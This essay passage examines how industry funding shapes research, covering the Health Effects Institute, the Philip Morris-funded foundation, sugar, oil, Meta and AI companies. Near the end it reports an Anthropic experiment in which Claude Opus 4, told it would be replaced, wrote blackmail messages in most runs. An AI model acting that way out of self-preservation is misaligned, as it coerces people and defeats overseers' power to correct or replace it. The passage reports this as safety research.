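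The Health Effects Institute's board is less independent than its committees. When the institute announced new directors in August 2020, it said that its industry and government sponsors had approved them. The companies and the EPA can therefore each block a candidate they distrust. At CTR, the cigarette makers chose the board alone.

Cohen and colleagues describe the institute as a respected source of funding and a possible model for tobacco. Because one of them, Robert O'Keefe, worked there, there is reason to examine the institute's record as well as its rules.

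#### The Six Cities reanalysis

In 1993 researchers at Harvard published a study of 8,111 people in six American cities. After allowing for smoking and other differences, they found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. They suspected fine particles, which come from burning coal, oil and wood. The study and a larger one from the American Cancer Society became the scientific basis for new air standards in 1997.

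The findings were costly to fossil-fuel power plants, according to Harvard Magazine (2018). When Douglas Dockery, who ran the study, went to testify to Congress in 1997, he met people in white lab coats holding signs that read "Harvard, release the data!" They worked for Citizens for a Sound Economy, an industry-backed group, as the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* recounts.

The protesters had a point, because a rule that costs an industry a lot of money should rest on data that somebody else has checked. But Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality. The institute proposed that an outside team examine the records without making them public.

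The team, led by Daniel Krewski, worked in two stages, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*. The researchers first audited a sample of the original data and recalculated the results. They found few errors; in 250 dates of death, for example, there were two discrepancies. They then tried other statistical methods to see whether the link between pollution and death would disappear.

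It did not, and in 2000 the institute confirmed the original findings, a result that critics of the standards didn't want. But the team's work also raised new questions. In the Cancer Society's data, the link with fine particles weakened when the researchers took sulphur dioxide into account, and it was stronger among people with less education.

In a similar situation, CTR had wanted the Framingham data for Carl Seltzer, whose conclusion it could predict. Krewski's team had no such history with either side, and both sides could examine its methods and results.

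Inside Climate News reports that groups allied with the fossil fuel and tobacco industries had led the effort to discredit the air pollution research, so its confirmation was certainly unwelcome to some companies. The confirmation is a weaker test of whether the institute could survive offending its own funders, because they made vehicles and the cost of the findings fell mainly on power plants, although engines emit fine particles too.

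A review the institute published in 2010 is a better test. It found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse, a finding against vehicle makers' interests. In 2025 the institute also published a study by Perry Hystad and colleagues suggesting that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies. Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen were still among its sponsors that year, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025).

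#### Who was paying by 2026

The recent threat to the institute's funding has come from the government. In the year to June 2025, the EPA's main grant provided $2.2 million, about half as much as the year before. Industry contributions hardly changed, at $5.25 million. The EPA also paid $5.1 million under separate contracts for energy research, and total income was $13.3 million. The institute spent $2.5 million more than it received.

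In September 2025 the EPA awarded a new grant of $15 million over five years, or $3 million a year. From 2015 to 2020 it gave $5 million a year, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), and the cut is larger after adjusting for inflation.

Excluding the energy contracts, industry provided about 70% of the money the Health Effects Institute received from the two sides in the year to June 2025, up from 55% the year before. The institute still called its funding "balanced" on its website in July 2025, but called it "joint" by February 2026.

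The balance of funding affects a body's incentives as well as its appearance. Suppose a body receives $5 million a year from companies and $5 million from the government, and either funder has a 40% chance of leaving if it dislikes a result. Offending either one would lose the body an expected $2 million a year, so its director has no financial reason to favor either funder. If the companies pay $7 million and the government $3 million, the expected loss is $2.8 million for offending the companies and $1.2 million for offending the government, which gives the director a financial reason to favor the companies.

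The arrangement also works best if the two funders want different things. HigherGov's record of the new grant lists both clean air and "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the EPA's funding goals. A government may reasonably want both, but if a regulator comes to share the vehicle makers' interests, it does little to balance their influence. This doesn't show that anyone has interfered with a study, and the five-year grant gives the institute some protection until August 2030.

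### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017 Philip Morris International promised $80 million a year for 12 years, almost $1 billion in all, to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its first head was Derek Yach, who had led the World Health Organization's work on an international tobacco treaty. The company was already selling Iqos and hoped smokers would switch to it.

Tobacco Asia reported the terms when the foundation began. Nobody from Philip Morris or any other tobacco company could help run it or influence its grants. The foundation would choose its own research agenda, own its data, publish freely and look for other funders. As written, these terms met most of the seven conditions.

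#### The foundation's case

The foundation has also defended its conduct. In a statement to Times Higher Education for *Force researchers to declare tobacco funding, scholars say* (2021), it said it required grantees to make their research public, including the raw data, and to disclose its funding when they submitted papers. Few earlier tobacco-funded bodies had promised to share raw data. The foundation argued that journals that rejected such work without reading it left policy makers less informed.

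The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World also paid for work that others neglected. Etter (2020), in *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World after two years*, found that it had approved $156 million in grants, including several to recipients in poorer countries, where money for tobacco control is scarce.

Axel Klein, who edited a journal that had published the foundation's grantees, told Times Higher Education that the foundation's critics were ignoring its status as an independent non-profit under American law. This is a poor argument, because CTR was also a non-profit.

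#### The critics' reading

In *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'*, Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone (2018) examined the certificate of incorporation, bylaws and pledge agreement behind the foundation's claims of independence and concluded that the protections had multiple loopholes.

One difficulty lies in the foundation's stated purpose. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* quotes it as supporting research to end smoking and "to address the impact of reduced worldwide demand for tobacco". According to Etter, its approach relied on lower-risk products and on changing tobacco farming. A scientist could work on these subjects with complete freedom and still spend years on questions that suited a company selling a cigarette substitute. Some of the questions were good, since smokers and farmers also need the answers.

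The money was also less secure than the announcement implied. The company was the foundation's only funder, and in September 2020, three years into its 12-year pledge, it cut the promised payments by more than half, to $35 million a year from 2022.

Tess Legg, Michel Legendre and Anna Gilmore found that only one of nine papers by authors the foundation had funded named Philip Morris as the original source of the money.

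The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids objected that the foundation had paid over $5 million to public relations firms that tobacco companies also used. The amount is small compared with $156 million in grants, and the Health Effects Institute spends about 14% of its budget on publishing and communication. The choice of firms is more troubling, given that Wynder's foundation shared a public relations agency with Philip Morris.

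Many institutions refused to deal with the foundation. *Heated tobacco products* reports that in January 2018 the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada said their schools would not work with it. *Public health round-up* reports that a year later the foundation wrote to the World Health Organization's board proposing to work together. The organisation's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, rejected the proposal and urged governments not to work with the foundation either.

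Because most tobacco researchers refused the foundation's money, it had to choose grantees from those who remained, who were more likely to agree with its approach. Critics could then cite its sympathetic grantees as proof of bias. They might have been right about the bias, but the boycott had probably added to it.

#### After Philip Morris

The foundation announced in September 2023 that it was ending its agreement with Philip Morris. The agreement ended in October, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Tobacco-Paid Science Still in Medical Journals* (2024), and the foundation later adopted a policy of refusing money from companies that make tobacco or non-medicinal nicotine products. In May 2024 it renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking.

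Early that year, in *PMI-funded foundation for a smoke-free world* (2024), people who had helped write the 2009 criteria tried to apply them to the changed foundation. They concluded that they could not do so properly because the foundation had not announced critical details of how it would govern itself and make decisions.

The most recent figures come from *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it's Shrinking* (2026), an analysis of the foundation's 2025 tax return by the campaign group Expose Tobacco. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of grants fell from 60 to 38, and payments to grantees fell from $27.7 million to $13.1 million. The foundation received $5,821 in new contributions in 2025. Its funding now comes mainly from investment returns on the money Philip Morris had already given. Its chief executive, Clifford Douglas, left in June 2025, and several other senior people with public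 health backgrounds also left.

Expose Tobacco suggests that more researchers may be refusing the foundation's grants, and prints no reply from the foundation. That is possible, but the foundation has given up its only large funder, so it would have to spend less even if everyone still wanted its money.

The group also treats the foundation's continued use of Philip Morris's money as an unresolved conflict of interest. This is only partly convincing, because the company cannot threaten to withhold money the foundation already has. In that respect, the foundation is now more independent of its original funder than the Health Effects Institute is of the vehicle makers.

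But the company's departure did not undo earlier choices about whom to fund. In 2025 the largest grantee was Knowledge-Action-Change, a British organisation that promotes switching to less harmful nicotine products. It received $2.6 million, about a fifth of all grant payments, and has received more than $13.5 million since 2017. Its projects include scholarships for new researchers. They may adopt the approach of those already funded, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation, without further involvement from Philip Morris. Other grants are harder to object to, such as $435,000 to support smoke-free mental health hospitals in Britain.

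### The three bodies compared

| Condition | CTR | Health Effects Institute | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed money | No: the companies set the budget | Partly: usually five-year terms | No until 2023; since then yes, but the fund is not being topped up |
| Board appointments | No: the companies chose the board | Partly: companies and government both approve members | Partly: the rules excluded the company, but critics found loopholes |
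| Choice of questions | No: little work on cigarettes and cancer | Yes: sponsors comment, scientists decide | Partly: a free choice within a purpose that suited the company |
| Peer review | Yes for grants, no for Special Projects | Yes, before and after each study | Unclear: key details unannounced in early 2024 |
| Data access | Left to each scientist | Partly: open results, confidential health records | Yes, on paper |
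| Right to publish | Yes for grants, not for Homburger's contract | Yes: a report on every study | Yes, on paper |
| Survival after bad news | No for Homburger | Yes: vehicle makers stayed after the 2010 review | No clear test |

CTR's strongest protections were peer review and the right to publish, which are also the ones its defenders talked about most. The companies could safely grant them because they controlled the money, the board and the range of research questions.

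Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2009 that no tobacco company had yet given research money to a truly independent third party. The vehicle makers were not necessarily more principled. The law required them to test their emissions, so they would have to pay for research anyway, and it was of little use to them unless the EPA believed it. Cigarette makers in 1954 had no such duty and no regulator to convince. They needed to reassure customers, and a fund that looked independent was enough to do that.

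### A compulsory levy

Governments can also make companies pay for research. Gilmore told Times Higher Education that "the tobacco industry should pay for research" through payments required by law, with someone outside the industry controlling the money. Thomas Eissenberg, one of Cohen's co-authors, has argued that if the public pays to test new tobacco products, it is in effect subsidising the companies that sell them.

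California has done something close to this for decades. In 1988 its voters approved a tax of 25 cents on each pack of cigarettes and set aside 5% of the proceeds for research, through a grant programme run by the University of California. The research share came to 1.25 cents a pack. After adjusting for inflation, that is about 35 times what cigarette makers first pledged to TIRC, which was one cent per 133 packs.

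The companies have no say in who gets this money and can't stop paying if they dislike a result. They also can't easily claim credit for the research, since the law forced them to contribute.

But a levy does not guarantee research funding. The California programme lost most of its budget in the year it turned James Enstrom down. Tobacco companies can lobby legislators to cut research they dislike, and Cohen and colleagues warn that a political compromise could give the industry seats on the committee that chooses projects. As people stop smoking, the levy's income also falls in proportion to cigarette sales, unless the rate is raised.

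A programme that voters created to fight smoking might also favour scientists who expect to find harm, so it needs open competition and outside reviewers as much as an industry-funded body does.

A fund's design also affects who pays for it. In *Experts’ views on how to design a tobacco control fund*, British specialists compared a higher tobacco tax, a tobacco tax set aside for a particular purpose, and a levy on the companies. They thought a higher tax would be simplest to run and that the Treasury would probably resist setting money aside. They liked the idea of a levy based on each company's sales or market share because the industry would pay for the damage it causes. Because many smokers are poor, they preferred a design that would not simply raise cigarette prices.

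No levy would have forced INBIFO to release its files. A public programme can pay scientists to repeat a company's experiments, but only if the scientists know what to look for. The company can still keep its own results secret unless another law requires it to disclose them.

Cohen and colleagues found that taxes and court orders were the funding arrangements public health researchers would accept most readily, but also the hardest to bring about. Direct company grants to universities were the easiest to arrange and the least acceptable. California got its research tax because voters could pass it by ballot without waiting for the legislature, an option that most countries do not have.

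## 1968 to 2026: whether other industries have behaved the same way

Independent funds and publication rights matter more if cigarette makers were not the only companies to hide bad results. Drug companies also tried to keep Betty Dong and Nancy Olivieri quiet, and industry-funded studies in medicine and nutrition tend to favour the funder. But the closest parallel to tobacco is an industry that paid for research, got an unwelcome result and had to decide what to do with it. Historians and lawyers have described such cases in sugar, oil and social media, and some critics see the same danger in artificial intelligence (AI). People noticed these cases because they resembled tobacco, so we can't tell from them how common the behaviour is.

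### Sugar and Project 259

In the 1960s scientists disagreed about whether sugar raises triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, more than starch does. This mattered to sugar companies because of a possible link with heart disease. Their Sugar Research Foundation, where Robert Hockett had worked before he joined the cigarette makers' fund, secretly paid for a 1967 review in the New England Journal of Medicine that discounted the evidence against sugar. The journal did not yet require authors to disclose their funding.

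In 1968 the foundation began an animal study called Project 259. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reconstructs its history from the industry's internal papers. W.F.R. Pover of the University of Birmingham received $29,304 to study ordinary rats and rats without gut bacteria. The foundation wanted to know whether the bacteria explained why sugar and starch seemed to affect the blood differently.

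In an early experiment, the urine of rats on a cereal-based diet unexpectedly contained more of a substance that blocks the enzyme beta-glucuronidase than the urine of rats fed sugar. Other scientists had linked high levels of this enzyme to bladder cancer.

In August 1970 Pover reported that triglycerides had fallen sharply in germ-free rats on a high-sugar diet. He planned to give the same rats bacteria and keep feeding them sugar. If their triglycerides then rose, he would have shown that gut bacteria helped sugar raise blood fats, at least in rats.

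He needed another 12 weeks of funding. In September John Hickson, who ran the foundation's research, told industry executives that the project's value was "nil", and the foundation did not extend the grant. At the average rate for the 27 months it had already funded, the remaining work would have cost about $3,000. Kearns and colleagues could find no published results from the project.

The Sugar Association, the American industry's trade body, replied in 2017 that the project had been late and over budget, and that it had ended while the foundation was reorganising. Equipment did arrive so slowly that Pover had not started the main experiment after a year. But the foundation cancelled the project 12 weeks before the end, when delays were a weaker reason to stop than they would have been halfway through.

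The results were less damaging than they can sound, because Pover had measured a substance that blocks an enzyme, which is much weaker evidence than a tumour. Kearns and colleagues argue that publication would probably have led regulators to examine sugar as a possible carcinogen. The Food and Drug Administration had removed cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners, from its list of safe foods in October 1969, but it did so because rats fed large amounts developed bladder tumours.

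There is also no sign that the foundation forbade him to publish. He hoped to find money elsewhere, and nobody knows whether he failed to find it or finished the work but had nothing worth publishing. The case resembles Homburger's loss of funding more than Philip Morris's suppression of DeNoble's paper, although Homburger's hamsters did have cancer.

### Oil companies and universities

Exxon's scientists began studying carbon dioxide and the climate in the late 1970s and published many papers on the subject in journals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the scientists' forecasts of rising temperatures remarkably accurate. Their claim that the company chose not to disclose its findings is only partly right, because of these papers.

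In 2017 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared ExxonMobil's scientific papers with the opinion-style advertisements it had placed in The New York Times. They found that 83% of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that humans were warming the climate, while 81% of the advertisements expressed doubt about it. ExxonMobil dismissed the study as the work of activists. If the count is right, Exxon's scientists were freer to publish than DeNoble was, but that made little difference to newspaper readers, who seldom see climate journals.

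#### The Dutch argument over oil money

Oil companies also pay for university research, and campaigners want universities to refuse it, as some refuse tobacco money. *Academic collaborations and public health* (Urai, 2026) compares how Dutch universities have treated the two industries.

Leiden University's *What can universities learn from their ties with the tobacco industry?* (2026) found that most universities had no explicit policy on tobacco and that various ties to the industry had persisted over the past two decades. The researchers had expected universities to have led the way in rejecting tobacco. They argue that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries both cast doubt on evidence of harm and promote technical solutions that protect their business, such as e-cigarettes and "blue" hydrogen, which is made from natural gas.

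The universities reply that research on cleaner energy needs the companies. Utrecht University's *Transparency research collaboration fossil industry* states that current projects with oil and gas producers must help to speed up the energy transition, phase out fossil fuels or avoid emissions. In March 2025 such companies directly provided 0.44% of the university's research funding, and another 0.26% came through consortia. DUB's *Academic staff* reports that when the University of Amsterdam put such projects on hold, thirty of its academics protested in an open letter.

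Oviedo-Trespalacios, Bouchaut and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety, security, and the unintended implications of cutting the academic ties* that work with oil companies produced methods of finding hazards that drug manufacturers and other industries now use. They warn that if universities cut these ties, researchers may lose access to information about operations such as deep-sea drilling and be less able to help prevent another oil rig disaster like Deepwater Horizon in 2010, and that consultants with lower standards might take their place. They accept that the oil industry has used academic partnerships in disinformation campaigns, and say that working with it must not become an excuse for delay.

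This is a good argument for access to drilling rigs and safety records, but a weaker one for taking money. A university could study a company's records at public expense, though the company might refuse to cooperate on those terms. Utrecht's figures also support both sides. A funder that provides less than 1% of the budget can hardly control a university, but the university could easily manage without it. The risk of control is greater for a research group that gets half its money from one oil company.

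Utrecht's condition also does not specify who chooses the research questions. A project on capturing carbon dioxide from a gas plant might meet the condition and still suit the gas company better than research on replacing the plant.

A Dutch coalition of critics spent three years collecting evidence of ties between universities and oil companies and published the 68 most striking cases, according to Climate Social Science Network's *The Dutch university* (2025). One involves a gag clause about harm to reputation, which would give a company the kind of control over a scientist that a right to publish is meant to prevent. But the most striking cases are a poor guide to the usual contract. *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education*, a review covering four English-speaking countries, found that universities' secrecy about these partnerships makes them hard to study. Utrecht's public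 list of projects is therefore useful even to people who think the university should end those projects.

Refusing oil funding also has different consequences from refusing tobacco funding, because hospitals, farms and freight companies cannot stop using oil overnight, and somebody has to study how to replace it safely. Leiden University's summary concedes that fossil fuels are more complicated to phase out, apart from "luxury emissions" such as those from holiday flights.

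### Social media and Project Mercury

American school districts are suing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and other social media companies for allegedly hiding the risks of their products from parents and teachers. A November 2025 filing by the districts' lawyers revealed an internal Meta study called Project Mercury. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that in 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happens when people stop using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

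According to the filing, Meta then called off the research and did not publish the result. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies, "doing research and knowing cigs were bad" and keeping quiet.

Meta says it stopped the research because the method did not work. Its spokesman Andy Stone says in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) that the study was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects. He says they could not, so the result showed only that people who already thought Facebook harmed them felt better when they quit.

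This objection is serious because a study of leaving Facebook can't use a placebo. People know they have left, and those who expect to feel better may say that they do. But a short break can also understate harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that damage built up over years may not disappear within weeks, and that leaving a platform while everyone else stays on it is like being a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. The pilot could therefore have overstated or understated the harm.

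Stone also said, correctly, that public research had already found the same effect. In an experiment published in 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks, and those people reported slightly better wellbeing. So the public probably lost little scientific knowledge when Meta kept its pilot private, but it could not know that Meta had found the effect too. The filing alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta may have answered honestly if it thought the pilot was worthless, but Congress could have judged the answer better if it had known about the pilot.

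#### What the other documents add

Project Mercury was one of many internal studies. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the districts' filing, cites a survey of 22,410 users from which Meta's researchers concluded, "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls". Such surveys record what users believe about Instagram, which is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. As Minnesota's lawyers did with the tobacco papers, the districts' lawyers chose the quotations, and Stone accused them of cherry-picking. Outsiders can check some of the context in partly unsealed Meta exhibits, which were filed in March 2026 and are listed on the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

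Jason Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate in written answers that Meta's lawyers reviewed all research on sensitive subjects, including harm to children, from design to the sharing of results. Meta denied that its lawyers could approve or reject projects and said they never edited findings. If Sattizahn is right, the arrangement was close to the one at R.J. Reynolds, where lawyers controlled research on smoking and health.

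In August 2026, about a week into a trial in California, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, roughly a month of its 2025 revenue, to settle related claims by 47 states. No jury reached a verdict, so the settlement does not establish whether Meta hid research. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Associated Press, 2026) lists terms that include limits on children's daily use, age checks and stronger parental controls. These may help children, but unlike Minnesota's settlement with the cigarette makers, they would not open the company's files.

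### Industry ties in prominent social media research

Meta also influences what outside scientists can study, because it holds much of the data they need. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues measured how many of the field's most visible papers had links to the industry. They collected 295 articles by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for authors whom Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had employed or funded, or who had worked with those companies' staff. They counted ties that fell within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

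| What they measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with at least one such tie | 49% |
| Papers that showed an industry tie anywhere in the text | 20% |
| Papers with an explicit declaration of competing interests | 13% |
| Papers with a tie, among the 227 that declared no competing interests | 42% |
| Papers whose academic editor had a recent tie, among the 167 with such an editor | 35% |

These figures are better evidence of how common undisclosed ties are than the tobacco study by McDonald and colleagues, because that study covered authors whom experts already suspected. But the figures come from a few prestigious journals, and the rate may differ in less prominent research.

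Only 21% of the authors had a tie, but a paper counted as tied if even one of its authors had one. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration, and almost everyone with six or more papers in the sample had a tie. We would expect this pattern if companies were selecting scientists, but also if they simply wanted to work with the best-known people in the field. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell which came first.

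They also estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. This number is less certain because journals rarely name reviewers, so they assumed that the anonymous ones resembled 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

The researchers also did not test whether papers with ties reached more favourable conclusions, so their results do not show that ties influenced the research. They found that ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Companies might prefer the first subject because it puts the responsibility on users. But ties may also be rarer in platform research because scientists can use mathematical models for much of their work on how information spreads through a network, and so need less help from companies.

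The true number of ties is probably higher. When the researchers checked the editors' CVs, they found that public records had shown only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. But other scientists will have trouble checking the study, because the researchers withheld their data to protect the people in it.

A company can keep a great deal of control over research even when the paper discloses everything. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes a study in which 12 of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees and all the measurements came from Meta's systems. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. The project's independent evaluator had earlier called the arrangement "independence by permission", because academics could study only what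 the company let them see.

### Artificial intelligence

The best-known comparison between AI and tobacco is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by the computer scientist Mohamed Abdalla and the physician Moustafa Abdalla. They argue that large technology companies fund universities for some of the same reasons cigarette makers did, including to look responsible and to find sympathetic academics. Wired reported in 2020 that they had examined 135 AI researchers at four leading North American universities and could determine the funding of 83. Of those, 48 (58%) had received money from a large technology company at some point. The figure shows how widespread the funding was, but it counts an old student fellowship the same as a large current grant.

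Universities depend on the AI industry for more than grants. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies had built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. An academic who wants to study such a model usually has to ask its owner for access.

AI companies have more control over what scientists can study than cigarette makers did. Ernst Wynder could buy cigarettes in a shop and test the tar without anyone's permission. A scientist can likewise pay to use a chatbot, and can download some models to examine them more closely. But a scientist who wants to know how months of conversation with a chatbot affect lonely teenagers needs records that only the company has.

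Some AI companies have also tried to control what their staff say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after Vox reported them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. In the dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper, Google said she had resigned and the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru and her co-authors published it a few months later, whereas DeNoble's lever study was still unpublished when he testified.

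#### Unfavourable results that companies published

AI companies have published findings about their own products that a cigarette maker would probably have kept secret. Philip Morris, for example, withdrew a paper about rats pressing a lever for nicotine. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an experiment in which it gave AI models control of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the models and was having an affair. Under one set of instructions, Claude Opus 4 wrote a blackmail message in 96% of the runs.

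The scenario was artificial and rivals' models behaved in much the same way, so the result did not put Anthropic's product at an obvious disadvantage. A more demanding test would be whether a company published a finding that its own model was much more dangerous than the others, or that the model's release should wait, since publishing it would do the company real harm. Readers also can't tell from published papers how many unfavourable results a company has kept to itself.

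Some AI company staff resigned in protest in 2026, which is evidence that insiders thought something was seriously wrong. But an employee may object to how fast a company is moving, or to the risks it accepts, without knowing of any hidden result. DeNoble's testimony was stronger evidence of suppression because he could describe a particular study and say who had ordered him to withdraw it.

#### Where the comparison with tobacco fails

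Cigarettes gave smokers pleasure but no medical benefit that could offset lung cancer. AI may help doctors diagnose disease and scientists make discoveries, so evidence of one harm isn't enough to decide whether people should use it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that technology companies can publish true findings about benefits, but object that readers may see only those findings.

The evidence of harm also differs. By 1964 the Surgeon General's committee had decades of deaths to count, while the worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened and may never happen. An AI company that calls those dangers uncertain may be right, whereas cigarette makers were wrong when they said the same about lung cancer in the 1960s. But uncertainty also makes it easier for a funder to influence a field by choosing which scientists to support. In Holman and Bruner's model, a company can bias a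 field only if honest scientists disagree about methods, and AI researchers disagree about many things.

The clearest difference is that AI companies announce risks themselves. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, and no cigarette company published anything comparable in 1954. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said in 2023 that there might be a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation.

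A warning can still help the company that gives it. A product that might endanger civilisation sounds powerful, which may attract investors. Strict safety rules can favour large companies that can afford to follow them, and talk of future catastrophe may distract from harm the products do now. After Congress put health warnings on cigarette packs, cigarette makers also used them to their advantage, telling juries that smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it.

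The AI companies' warnings may still be sincere. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He held that view before he had an AI product to sell. But the public can learn little about a company's own test results from its general warnings about AI, and a company could sincerely give such warnings for years without disclosing a particular bad result.
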